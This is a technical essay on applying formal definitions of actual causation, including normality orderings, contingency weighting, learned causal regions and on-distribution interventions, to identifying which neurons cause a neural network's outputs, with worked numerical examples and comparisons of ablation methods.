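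The rule does not cover variables that depend directly on the context, which for a network is its input. In a transformer, every attention head and feed-forward block reads from a shared stream that starts with the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). The analyst has to include the embeddings as endogenous variables, because otherwise every component would depend directly on the context and the rule would cover none of them.

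The resulting ordering is short, but it doesn't work as a filter because it rejects every witness unless the tester also changes the embeddings. Without that change, each witness breaks an equation that the actual run follows. Beckers and Vennekens' objection about a single broken equation therefore applies to the whole network.

To avoid this, the analyst can make every neuron an exception to Normal Causality and rank its values by how close they are to a default. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 feed-forward neurons. A 16-bit default for each neuron would take less than a megabyte.

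One default per neuron may be too crude, however, because what is typical for one variable can depend on another. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine that the department chair forbids professors to take pens, and Professor Smith takes one anyway. The policy changes what is typical for him without changing what he does, which is one of their reasons for keeping the normality ordering separate from the equations. Similarly, a neuron that responds to French might typically be active in French text and inactive elsewhere. A table could list the neuron's typical value for each setting of its parents, but it would again be enormous unless the analyst had a formula for what is typical. The weights don't provide that formula, since they only determine what the neuron does.

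In their earlier paper, Halpern and Hitchcock conjecture that a modeller can always add variables to make departures from the equations unnecessary. In the story of the two bodyguards, a variable for the second bodyguard's intentions does this. But they note that the added variables may not correspond to anything real. In a network, that would mean explaining a neuron's behaviour by a part the network does not have.

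### Many changes at once

Suppose the analyst has chosen a default for every neuron. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's guideline, the filter rejects a witness if even one variable becomes less typical. This rarely matters for a witness that changes two variables but matters a great deal for one that changes hundreds.

An illustrative calculation, not a published result, shows how fast the effect grows. Suppose a witness changes m variables, and each is equally likely to become more or less typical, independently of the others. The chance that all of them become more typical is 2⁻ᵐ, which is 1 in 32 for five variables, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and less than one in a million for 20. The filter would therefore remove nearly every large witness, leaving a definition that admits almost no causes instead of too many.

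Real activations are not independent, so 1,000 changes may behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. But even if each of 1,000 independent changes had a 99% chance of being towards the default, the chance that all of them were towards the default would be only about 0.004%.

The bigger weakness of the calculation is that it treats witnesses as random, when testers can choose which variables to put in the contingency and move each one towards its default. This is how the small contributor c passed the filter earlier. But testers don't directly choose how later units respond, and those responses also count because the ordering compares whole worlds. Turning off one early neuron can change thousands of later activations, even if the contingency is empty.

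Suppose an early neuron feeds 1,000 later units, whose contributions to a readout are all positive and have a default of 0. Turning the neuron off lowers 500 of the contributions by 0.02 each and raises the other 500 by 0.01 each, so the sum falls by 5. If the margin is 3, the readout stops, and the neuron is a but-for cause. But the filter rejects this witness because 500 units have moved away from their defaults. If the tester freezes those 500 units at their actual values, the sum falls by 10 and every remaining change is towards a default, so the filter accepts a test with a contingency of 500 variables after rejecting the simplest one.

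The analyst could close this loophole by treating every override except that of the candidate itself as atypical. The contingency would then have to be empty, and an early neuron would be a cause only if every later unit that changes moves towards its default. Very few early neurons would meet that condition, so most of the remaining causes would be near the output, where there are few later units to change.

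### Adding up ranks

A total order, such as the ranks in Halpern's 2008 proposal, avoids incomparability. We can extend those ranks to many variables by giving each variable's value a rank and adding the ranks. If rank 1 means roughly "one in ten" and rank 2 "one in a hundred", adding ranks is like multiplying the probabilities of independent events.

With ranks, a witness can pass even if it moves some units to less typical values. Suppose a unit has rank 0 at its default and rank 1 otherwise, and a witness changes 20 units, each equally likely to move to its default or away from it. The witness passes if at least ten move to their defaults, which has a probability of 59%. Under the partial order, the probability was less than one in a million.

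Additive ranks act as a soft limit on the size of a witness when most changes move variables away from their defaults. In the eleven-unit readout, suppose the default is on. Each unit's best witness turns off six units, so it has rank 6. If every change adds 1, a cause that needs k other changes has a best witness of rank k + 1, so the ranks order causes in the same way as the degree of responsibility. Rarer changes add more, so an upper limit on rank would allow many common changes or a few rare ones.

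If off is the default, the ranks favour larger witnesses instead. The actual world then has rank 11, and turning off six units gives a world of rank 5. So additive ranks restrict witness size only through the choice of defaults.

They also create a new way to get around the filter. Suppose that in the readout that fires at 10, the silent unit d's fall from 0 to −2, which the partial order ruled out, has rank 4. If the prompt has also activated four units that don't affect the readout, each with rank 1, the tester can include them in the contingency and reset them to their defaults. The witness is then as normal as the actual world, so d is a cause again. The updated definition doesn't forbid irrelevant variables in the contingency, and a large network probably has many.

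The original wording of the 2008 filter makes this even easier, because Halpern requires only that the contrast value and the contingency hold in some world that is no less normal than the actual one. If ranks depend only on the variables' values, every other variable in that world can be at its default, so the tester doesn't have to reset anything.

### What is a neuron's default?

The analyst has to choose the defaults whether the order is partial or total. Interpretability researchers make much the same choice when they ablate a component, which means replacing its activation to see what the model does without it. Each of the four common replacements rests on a different assumption about what it means for a component to contribute nothing.

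Zero ablation treats zero as a component's normal output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, divides a head's output into its average over a set of reference inputs and a part specific to the current input. Setting the output to zero removes both. If later layers rely on the average as a constant, removing it can disrupt the model's computation even though the average carries no information about the prompt.

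Mean ablation keeps the average and removes only the part specific to the input. It assumes the average is an ordinary value, which may be false. A neuron that is 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes.

An activation taken from another input is a value the component really produces, but it can carry information about that input. It may also preserve the information the researcher wanted to remove. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) found this second problem in a transformer that infers formulas from data. After the researchers replaced its activations with values from other inputs, the model still predicted the sine operator well, so the test could not show which components were responsible for that prediction.

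The fourth option is an optimised constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement deletes information about the current input and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they choose the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to the original model's. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a smaller average effect by their measure, so the default is by design the value that makes the component look least important. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead starts from the component's mean and adjusts it to minimise the model's error on the task, which may lead to a different constant.

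The choice of normality ordering can determine whether a neuron is a cause. Suppose a readout fires when its inputs sum to at least 10. One neuron contributes 2 and the others contribute 9 in total, so the sum is 11.

| Default | Neuron's contribution at the default | Sum | Is the neuron a but-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| Mean | 1.5 | 10.5 | No |
| Value from one other input | 0.5 | 9.5 | Yes |
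| Value from a different input | 2.5 | 11.5 | No |
| Optimised constant | 1.8 | 10.8 | No |

The answers do not change if the tester may use any contrast value that is at least as close to the default as the actual value is. With a default of 2.5, none of these values lowers the sum, so the neuron is not a cause under any contingency.

Measurements on real models also vary with the value used to replace a component's output. In 2024, Li and Janson tested the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, replacing the output with an optimised constant had 11.1% of the effect of replacing it with zero, 33.0% of the effect of using the mean, and 17.7% of the effect of using the value from a randomly chosen input. A fixed cutoff would therefore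 give very different lists of important components depending on the replacement.

The differences can be larger when researchers replace many activations at once. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found small circuits by replacing everything outside them with values from a corrupted prompt. When the researchers used mean values instead, two circuits for a task involving docstrings (the descriptions programmers attach to code) had zero accuracy, though another still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the replacement values grows with the number of connections removed. If so, the choice of defaults matters most for large contingencies, which are also the main reason the definitions admit too many causes.

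Some findings depend less on the default. Li and Subramani set components to zero, then repeated the experiments with mean values and reached the same conclusions. Those conclusions were about whole circuits, such as how specific a circuit is to one task, so individual components could still have changed status. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify backup heads in GPT-2 small, scoring rankings of heads on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rankings based on removing one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753 depending on the replacement, while the paper's conditional method scored at least 0.941 with all four replacements. In this one task on one small model, the choice of what else to remove mattered more than the replacement value.

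The choice of inputs can also change the list of causes without changing the mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five language models, varying how common the input tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens usually worked for the others too. Repeated runs on the same group also gave different circuits. So if two defaults give different lists of causes, the network may still work the same way in both cases.

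### Outputs with nothing unusual behind them

Even if everyone agreed on the defaults, the filter would fail for the most ordinary outputs, as it did for the eleven units when their default was "on". If every variable has its single most typical value, every witness is less normal than the actual world, so the filter rejects them all and the output has no cause. Additive ranks give the same result, because the actual world has the lowest possible rank.

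Activations in a real network are rarely exactly at their defaults, but the problem also arises when they are close. Suppose 100 units feed a readout and each contribution is 0.01 away from its typical value. A contribution above its typical value can fall by at most 0.02 before it becomes less typical than it actually was, and one below cannot fall at all. An admissible witness can therefore lower the sum by at most 2, even if every contribution is above its typical value. If the margin is 3, the readout's firing has no cause, whichever units the tester includes in the contingency.

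This is a serious limitation because researchers often want to explain routine behaviour, such as how a model completes an easy sentence correctly. Halpern and Hitchcock also reply that actual causation is meant to be selective, and that the equations already represent everything the outcome depends on. This is reasonable when someone investigating an accident wants to know what went wrong. But when a researcher wants to know how the network produced a normal answer, the filter leaves only the equations, which the researcher already had.

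Using normality only as a grade avoids this, because an event stays on the list even if its best witness is less normal than the actual world. Suppose an ordinary output depends on two units, one of which is off for one input in ten and the other for one in 10,000. Turning off the first produces a witness of rank 1, and turning off the second produces one of rank 4. The filter rejects both witnesses, while the grade keeps both units as causes and ranks the first higher. Halpern and Pearl proposed a similar idea in their 2001 paper, where an event could be a cause "at rank k", with k being the rank of the most normal world that shows it to be a cause. They dropped it from the 2005 version.

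The grade is also less affected by resetting irrelevant units, because this lowers the rank of every candidate's best witness by about the same amount and leaves the candidates' order mostly unchanged. But nearly every neuron counts as a cause again, and the grade is informative only if the ordering can compare the neurons' witnesses. A partial order leaves most large witnesses incomparable. Additive ranks can compare them all, but they require the analyst to put every neuron's departures from its default on a common scale.

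## Can contingencies be weighted or learned instead of ranked?

With a normality ordering, an event is a cause if it has even one witness that is normal enough. Halpern and Hitchcock's grade likewise depends only on the most normal witness. Another approach is to put a probability distribution over contingencies and measure how often the outcome depends on the candidate cause. This gives every candidate a number, so any two can be compared, and an analyst can estimate that number by sampling instead of searching for a witness.

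### How often a unit matters

Suppose a readout fires if at least one of 21 units is on, and all 21 are on. For any one of the units, the other 20 have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, and that unit is decisive only when the other 20 are all off. One such setting is enough under the updated definition, so the unit is a cause. But if all the settings are equally likely, the unit is decisive with a probability of about one in a million, and any reasonable cut-off on this probability would exclude it. The same cut-off would exclude the other 20 units, leaving the firing without a cause.

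The score depends heavily on the distribution, even when the weights and the actual run stay the same. If each unit is independently off for 90% of inputs, the other 20 are all off together for 12% of inputs. If each is instead on for 90% of inputs, that probability falls to 1 in 10²⁰.

In the readout with eleven equal units and a threshold of 6, a unit is decisive when exactly five of the other ten are on. That happens 24.6% of the time if each unit is on for half of the inputs, but only 0.15% of the time if each is on for 90% of them. The degree of responsibility is 1/6 in both cases.

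Averaging can also separate contributors that the normality ordering left incomparable. In the readout that fires at 10, suppose a and b can each contribute anything from 0 to 5 and c anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Switching a between 0 and 5 changes the outcome for 10% of the settings of b and c. Switching c between 0 and 1 changes it for only 2% of the settings of a and b, so a scores five times as high.

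But a was a but-for cause in the actual run, which a score of 10% doesn't show. An average over all settings describes how the mechanism behaves in general, not what caused the outcome in one particular run. The published measures differ mainly in how much of the actual run they keep.

### Sampling what is normal

Beckers and Vennekens weight the probability that the effect would not occur without the cause by how normal the cause's absence is. In their example of a contest, a first throw of 1 wins a car, and any other first throw almost certainly loses it. The normality of not throwing a 1 is 0.9, and the probability of then losing the car is 0.99997. The throw therefore scores 0.9 × 0.99997, or almost 0.9, although the normality filter excluded it altogether.

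In 2017 Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe proposed a measure with a similar first term and a second term for sufficiency:

strength = P(C = 0) × N + P(C = 1) × S.

P(C = 0) and P(C = 1) measure how normal it is for the candidate to be absent or present. N is the probability that the outcome fails when the candidate is absent and the other causes keep their actual values. S is the probability that the outcome occurs when the candidate is present and the other causes take new values, sampled according to how normal they are. The idea is that people imagine normal alternatives more often. When they imagine the candidate absent, they check whether it was necessary, and when they imagine it present, they check whether it would have been sufficient in other circumstances.

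Suppose that lightning has a probability of 0.1 and a dropped match a probability of 0.5, and that both occur.

| Forest | Strength of the lightning | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Wet (needs both) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Dry (needs either) | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

The rarer event is the stronger cause in the wet forest and the weaker one in the dry forest. Earlier studies had found the first pattern. The second was a new prediction, and Icard, Kominsky and Knobe found it in two studies of people's judgments.

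The measure also gives the right order in the pens story, where a problem arises only if both the professor and the assistant take a pen. If the probability of taking one is 0.1 for the professor and 0.9 for the assistant, the professor's strength is 0.99 and the assistant's is 0.19. Halpern and Hitchcock report that when Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment, the professor's average rating was 4.05, also well above the assistant's. If the professor is allowed to take pens too, so that his probability rises to 0.9, the assistant's strength rises to 0.91. The assistant's rating also rose, as the measure predicts. But participants rated both people below the neutral point, while the measure gives both 0.91, close to its maximum.

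Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas later proposed that people imagine possibilities that are both likely and similar to what happened, and judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the effect across those possibilities. In 2023 they reported that their account explained data from existing and new experiments better than rival measures.

The difference between the two measures matters for networks. In the 21-unit readout, with each unit on half the time, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe's formula gives every unit a strength of 0.5, because each is always sufficient and never necessary. But a unit with no connection to the readout also gets almost exactly 0.5, since the readout would nearly always fire anyway. The formula therefore works only if someone has already excluded the disconnected units. Correlation doesn't require this step, because it gives a disconnected unit a score of 0 under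 the same distribution, although it gives each of the 21 connected units only about 0.0007.

### Giving every state the same weight

Sampling by normality requires someone to decide what is normal. *What caused what?* avoids this by giving every possible state the same weight. It considers all counterfactual states together instead of looking for one suitable contingency. It covers systems of interacting elements, including artificial neural networks.

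Suppose a group of units is in state x, and the outcome at the next step is y. The analyst holds the group at x, puts the remaining units W into each of their possible states w, and averages:

π(y | x) = (1/|Ω_W|) Σ_w p(y | do(x, W = w)).

Ω_W is the set of possible states of W, and "do" means that the analyst sets the values by intervention. The causal strength depends on the ratio of this average to the probability of y when nothing is held fixed. In the dry forest, holding the lightning at 1 raises the probability of fire from 3/4 to 1. In the wet forest, it raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2. The ratio is larger in the wet forest, so the lightning is a stronger cause there.

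This measure can also exclude small contributors. Suppose a, b and c can only be on or off. Holding a on raises the probability that the readout fires from 1/4 to 1/2, but holding c on leaves it at 1/4, so c is not a cause. The measure extends to groups of units, and to effects as well as causes.

Equal weights keep the score from depending on which states are common. This is also a weakness, because in a trained layer with thousands of units, most combinations of activations may never occur for any input, yet they count as much as the ones that do.

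The measure also covers only direct causes, from one time step to the next, which in a feed-forward network means from one layer to the next. *What caused what?* notes that an analyst could skip intermediate steps, but would then ignore their actual states. Those states distinguished the two assassins. If we skip the step where the backup would act, the first assassin's act and the backup's readiness get equal scores, even though the backup never touched the drink.

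### Regions where a variable makes no difference

Another way to stay close to the actual run is to work out which variables matter in circumstances like the actual ones. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. One of its examples is a robot that pushes a block across a table in a room full of objects. Any of the objects could have been in the way, so standard definitions count every object's position as a cause of the block's movement.

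In their simplest version, positions run from 0 to 1,000, the block is at 500, the pusher is at 499 and an obstacle is at 200. The pusher moves the block to 501. If the obstacle had been at 501, the block would have stayed at 500, so the obstacle's position is a but-for cause. But only one of its 1,001 possible positions would have made a difference. Chuck and colleagues compare calling it a cause to blaming the Queen of England for someone's dead flowers because she could have watered them.

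Their solution divides the system's states into regions and labels each region with a set of variables. A region labelled X is an invariant preimage if any two states in it that agree on X have the same outcome. States where the obstacle is out of the block's way belong to the region labelled with the pusher alone, and states where it is in the way belong to the region labelled with both the pusher and the obstacle.

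X = x is then a functional actual cause of the outcome if these conditions hold:

- X = x and the outcome both happened.
- Contrastive necessity: the outcome changes for some contrast value of X, possibly with other variables frozen at their actual values. This is the same test as in the modified definition.
- Functional sufficiency: the actual state lies in the region labelled X. (The definition also requires the outcome to hold while X keeps its actual value, which is automatic here.)
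- Global minimality: no other valid way of dividing and labelling the states has a lower cost, where the cost is Σ |I_k| × |b_k|. |I_k| is the number of states in region k and |b_k| is the number of variables in its label.

The last condition favours short labels across the whole system, so the cause of one event depends on how the analyst labels states that never happened.

Chuck and colleagues illustrate this with a mover that can start at positions 0 to 3 and an obstacle at positions 0 to 2. The mover advances one step unless the obstacle is directly in front of it. The obstacle blocks the mover in two of the 12 states. The intended labelling uses both variables for those two states and the mover alone for the other ten. Summed over all states, that is 2 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 14 variables, compared with 24 if both were used everywhere.

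However, a labelling with a lower cost, 12, also satisfies the conditions. It gives every state a single variable, but in some states it marks the obstacle alone as the cause of the mover's free movement. To prevent this, Chuck and colleagues add a condition called α₀-sufficiency, which limits the proportion of settings of the remaining variables that would change the outcome while X stays the same.

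If nothing is frozen, only a limit from 1/3 up to just under 1/2 gives the intended labels. Below 1/3, the obstacle again becomes part of the cause whenever the mover is at 0 or 1, even if the way is clear. At 1/2 or slightly above, the obstacle alone becomes the cause in one of the blocked states. A frequency threshold therefore does part of what the regions were supposed to do, although Chuck and colleagues found that the threshold did not work without the regions either.

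### A minimum share of contrast values

Chuck and colleagues propose a similar condition for necessity, called α-necessity. It requires that at least a proportion α of the candidate's possible values change the outcome, rather than just one. For the obstacle, the proportion that change it is 1/1,001, so any α above about 0.1% excludes the obstacle.

The condition would also change the result in another of their examples, a chatbot that repeats whatever a user types. An engineer has 1,000 possible actions, one of which would crash the chatbot. The engineer does something else, the user types something offensive and the chatbot repeats it. Under the modified definition, the engineer's action is by itself a cause of the offensive output. With α-necessity, it is a cause only if the threshold is 0.1% or lower. Distance in space is irrelevant here, so a rule that ignored faraway objects would not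 help. Chuck and colleagues left α-necessity for future work and did not require it in their search for causes.

In a network, the proportion depends on the range of values the model allows. In the readout with a sum of 11 and a threshold of 10, the silent unit d stops the firing only if its contribution falls below −1. A quarter of its values do this if d can range from −2 to 2, but only 1% do if it can range from −2 to 98. Extending the range upward makes d look less important, even though the values that stop the firing are the same. Under the existential definitions, extending a range can only help a unit pass the necessity test.

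### Learning the regions from observations

Finding the best labels by exhaustive search is impractical for all but tiny systems. Even the 12-state example has 4¹² possible labellings, or nearly 17 million. Chuck and colleagues therefore use a method called JACI (Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference), which trains two neural networks together. The first takes the current state and chooses which variables to keep. The second predicts the outcome from those variables alone. Training minimises

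number of variables kept + β × prediction error,

added up over the observed states, where β sets how much accuracy matters. The first network therefore learns to keep a variable only in states where it improves the prediction.

JACI learns from observations without intervening, so it never directly tests necessity. The design of the first network only makes the chosen variables more likely to satisfy that condition.

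Chuck and colleagues tested JACI in three settings. Random Vectors is a set of seven artificial systems with one to three possible causes, each represented by four numbers (20 in one version). Mini-Breakout is a simplified video game with six variables: the action, the paddle, the ball and three bricks. 2D Robot Pushing has seven variables: the action, the pusher, the block, the target and three obstacles. The best of the three rival methods measured how sensitive a learned prediction was to small changes in each variable.

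| Test | JACI's error | Best rival's error |
|---|---|---|
| Random Vectors, one possible cause | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| Random Vectors, three separate possible causes | 4.5% | 41% |
| Random Vectors, three-step chain | 9.3% | 46% |
| Random Vectors, 20 numbers per variable | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Mini-Breakout | 3.6% | 10% |
| 2D Robot Pushing | 13% | 22% |

JACI had the lowest error in every test, and its lead was largest when there were several causes. With 20 numbers per variable, however, its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers could not explain why the chain was harder for JACI than the other artificial systems were. JACI also needed careful tuning, because training could otherwise end with the first network keeping every variable or none.

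In the two simulations, the correct answers came from the simulator's record of which objects had interacted. The test therefore shows that JACI can detect interactions, but it is weaker evidence that its answers match a philosophical definition of causation. Interactions were rare (less than 1% of time steps in Mini-Breakout), so the researchers chose test states so that about half contained one. The error rates might differ in ordinary play.

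All the variables in these simulations were objects or actions, not the internal units of a trained network. To apply JACI to internal units, a researcher would have to choose among thousands of neurons for each input, rather than seven objects. Also, if two neurons always have the same activation, they predict the output equally well, so JACI could keep the one that has no connection to the output. A researcher with access to the weights could check for this by intervening on the neurons, which JACI does not do.

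### Averaging over what to hold fixed

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit interventions and starts from the modified definition, in which a contingency can only freeze variables at their actual values. It averages over many sets of frozen variables instead of checking whether some set reveals a dependence, and calls the result probabilistic causal impact.

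In one of their examples, a person drops a lit match and starts a fire at a petrol station. The person may be standing next to a pump, or they may be 200 feet away and the match sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station. In both cases, some witness makes dropping the match a cause. A weighted average can give the person less responsibility in the second case, because the fire depended on an unlikely chain of events.

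To score a variable, the analyst repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a set of candidate causes that includes the variable, a set of other variables to freeze, and a value for any randomness in the model.
2. Run the model with the candidate causes at their actual values, to check that the outcome still occurs.
3. Run it again with contrast values drawn from a second distribution, to check whether the outcome now fails.
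4. Score 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. (Outcomes measured on a continuous scale need a different scoring rule.)

The variable's score is the average multiplied by the probability that a random draw of candidate causes includes that variable. In a network without randomness, the first run always reproduces the actual outcome, so only the second run matters.

Urbaniak and colleagues describe a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her without checking it. If she had been a man, she would have failed the check, and if her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her, so neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause of the rejection. But she did not actually fail a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause under the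 modified definition and her credit is not.

In a second version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men and makes occasional exceptions. With no variables frozen, Alice's credit scores 0.240 and her gender 0.210. If the draw may freeze whether she failed a check, her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199, which is the intended order. These figures come from averaging the two runs separately and multiplying the results. If both runs share the same draw, which the paper describes as its default, her gender scores 0.394 and her credit 0.298.

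### What a positive score means

Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every cause under the modified definition has some contingency that adds to its score. In principle, averaging therefore loses no causes, so it also doesn't shorten the list unless the analyst chooses a cut-off above zero.

A variable can even get a positive score without being a cause. Suppose we add Alice's shoe size as a third candidate in the version of the bank without chance. If every non-empty set of candidates is equally likely, and we freeze the failed check half the time, her gender scores 6/14, her credit 4/14 and her shoe size 3/14. Her shoe size scores half as much as her gender because it is counted along with her gender when a draw changes both. The minimality condition AC3 would remove it, but the average has no such condition.

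This problem could be severe in a network. If each draw changes about half the neurons, the output will probably change almost every time, and every neuron will score about 0.5 whatever it does. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that large sets can make individual contributions hard to isolate, and they let the analyst limit the set size. Changing one candidate at a time reduces the score for Alice's shoe size to zero. But each of the eleven equal units also scores zero, because none of them can stop the readout while the others stay on. So in choosing a set size, the analyst again has to trade off excluding irrelevant units against including redundant causes.

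Sampling can handle larger models than exact search. In a benchmark based on people throwing stones, with a one-hour limit, exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. Sampling kept working up to somewhere between 73 and 145 variables, and identified the right causes 85% of the time in models of up to 89. But in that benchmark, freezing more variables in a working contingency never stopped it from working, so the researchers could concentrate on small contingencies without losing much. Deep networks don't have this property in general. The early unit with 1,000 routes to the output was a cause when the tester froze 500 later units, but freezing all 1,000 would block its effect completely.

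### Rare but decisive contingencies

Urbaniak and colleagues identify the main risk of their approach. If only a few contingencies reveal a dependence, averaging them with the many others can hide it, or the sample may miss those few.

In a version of the poisoning network with 20 backup units, unit a is active and drives the output by itself. The backups are silent, but each would become active and drive the output if a were off. Under the modified definition, a is a cause because turning it off while holding all 20 backups at zero turns the output off. If even one backup is not held, it becomes active and keeps the output on. When the analyst holds each backup at zero independently with probability one half, all 20 are held in only one draw in 1,048,576 on average. Unit a therefore scores about one in a million, even though it alone drove the output in the actual run.

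This is the same score each unit had in the first example, where all 21 units were active and none was needed. The average cannot distinguish a single active cause with many idle backups from a large group of active causes. Halpern and Hitchcock's grade would not understate a's role in this way, because it depends on the best witness, however rare.

Suppose instead that the analyst first picks how many backups to freeze, with every number from 0 to 20 equally likely, and then picks that many at random. All 20 are now frozen in one draw in 21, so a's score is about 50,000 times higher than before. Both distributions are natural ways of having no preference, the first between sets and the second between sizes, and the network provides no reason to choose one over the other.

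Taking more samples raises the chance of finding the decisive contingency, but the estimate still converges on the same tiny score. If that contingency has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including it even once, and a 95% chance requires about three million samples. At 1,000 runs per second, three million samples take 50 minutes for one neuron and about three and a half years for all 36,864 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 small.

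## Can staying on distribution serve as the normality ordering?

Defaults, ranks and sampling weights might come from a network's activations, since its weights do not supply them. A researcher can run the network on many ordinary inputs, record the units' activations, and admit a contingency only if the activations it produces resemble the recorded ones. Activations that pass this test are on distribution.

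The researcher can measure this without considering morals, laws or conversational context, so two people who use the same inputs and the same measure will get the same answer. The test also excludes extreme values. In the eleven-unit readout, where every unit is at 0 or 1 on ordinary inputs, the tester cannot set one unit to −4 to make another decisive. Because the test limits how far each variable can move, a limit on the size of the witness also limits how far the contingency can push the network.

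The proposal holds the witness to a fixed standard, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock's filter compares it with the actual world. Their filter leaves an output with nothing unusual behind it without a cause, because every witness is less normal than the actual world. The proposal only requires the witness to be ordinary, so routine outputs can have causes.

The standard can apply to a larger or smaller part of the network at once. Let a(x) be all the activations the network produces on input x.

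| Version | What the witness must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Unit | Each unit's value lies within the range it covers on ordinary inputs |
| Layer | The joint state of one layer resembles that layer's state on some ordinary input |
| Network | The activations of all layers together resemble a(x) for some ordinary input x |

### States that no input produces

The network version is the strictest and excludes almost everything. It has the same problem as the rule that variables normally follow their equations, because overwriting a unit beyond the first layer breaks that unit's equation. In the small example network in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), two successive hidden layers satisfy H₂ = f₂(H₁) on every input. Setting a non-zero entry of H₂ to zero while leaving H₁ unchanged therefore creates a combination that no input produces.

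The size of the change does not matter. A researcher could tolerate small mismatches, but then a unit would be a cause only if a small change to it could alter the output.

Freezing a unit makes a difference only if the unit would otherwise have changed, and in that case freezing it also violates the unit's equation. So under the modified definition, every contingency that makes a difference leads to an unreachable state. For example, Strobel and colleagues found that a loan applicant's negative cashflow was a cause of the high risk score only with unsecured exposure held at "no". Changing the cashflow while holding exposure fixed describes an applicant who breaks the causal model's rule linking the two features.

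One kind of witness stays on distribution. If the tester overwrites the whole first layer with its values from another input x′, every later unit follows its equation and the network ends up in the state a(x′). This witness counts as on distribution only because worlds leave out the exogenous variables, which include the input. Halpern and Hitchcock justify leaving them out on the grounds that interventions never change them. If a world also included the input, this witness would combine one prompt with another prompt's activations, so it would be off distribution too.

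The replacement has to be complete. Overwriting only the tenth layer leaves the first nine with values from the actual input, which do not match the new values in the tenth. In a language model, the replacement must also cover every token position at which the two prompts differ, because activations at later positions depend on those at earlier ones. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that even if an added vector forces the activations at one position to match those from another prompt, the activations at the next position will almost surely differ.

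A complete replacement makes the witness very large. In GPT-2 small, each token's embedding has 768 numbers, and swapping one word for another changes nearly all of them. To test a single number, the tester must put the other 767 in the contingency, which would exceed any useful limit on witness size. Clause (b) of the updated definition then requires that restoring this one number brings back the original output, which will rarely happen. Under the modified definition, variables in the contingency must keep their actual values, so all 768 numbers have to be in the cause. The cause is then in effect a word of the prompt, although the researcher asked about the network's internal parts.

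A late neuron can still be a cause under the updated definition. The tester sets the embeddings to those of the other prompt and gives the neuron the value it would have there, which produces the world a(x′) and so satisfies the restriction. But clause (b) requires the original output to return when only the neuron is reset to its actual value, and also for every partial mixture of the two prompts' embeddings. Few neurons in a wide network could restore the output under all these conditions, so the restriction reduces the set of causes from nearly every neuron to almost none.

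### Changing the input instead of the unit

A researcher who wants only reachable states could change the input instead of overwriting activations. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalises this kind of reasoning. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the causal laws and traces every change to the exogenous variables, whereas an ordinary intervention makes its premise true by a "small miracle", a local change in the laws. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) likewise leaves every structural equation unchanged and lets new exogenous values depend on the actual ones.

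Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, applies the idea to neurons. Setting a neuron to zero puts the network in a state it can't otherwise reach, so Bleher instead changes the input step by step until the chosen neurons become inactive, runs each new input through the unchanged network, and checks which other neurons changed by more than a set margin. Bleher does this partly because intervening on neurons one at a time links each neuron to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the architecture. The updated definition has much the same problem.

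But this method no longer isolates the neuron's own effect. For one test, Bleher built a network by hand that sorts points in the plane into four quadrants. The strongest links ran in both directions between the neuron for a quadrant and the two first-layer neurons that detect the signs of the coordinates. The quadrant neuron comes later, so it cannot affect the first layer. The first-layer neurons changed because the input did. Such a link therefore shows that two neurons change together along a path of inputs, which can happen even if neither affects the other. Causal models normally exclude such reasoning from effects back to causes.

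### Ordinary values in combinations that never occur

The unit version is much weaker, because it ignores how the units vary together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove how much this matters for patching single units. Take a set of natural states, and build new states by combining some coordinates of one with the remaining coordinates of another. The new states always stay in the set only if the set already contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately:

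M = I₁ × I₂ × … × I_d,

where M is the set of natural states and I_k is the set of values of coordinate k. A disc of radius r around the origin does not have this property. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but combining them can give (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre.

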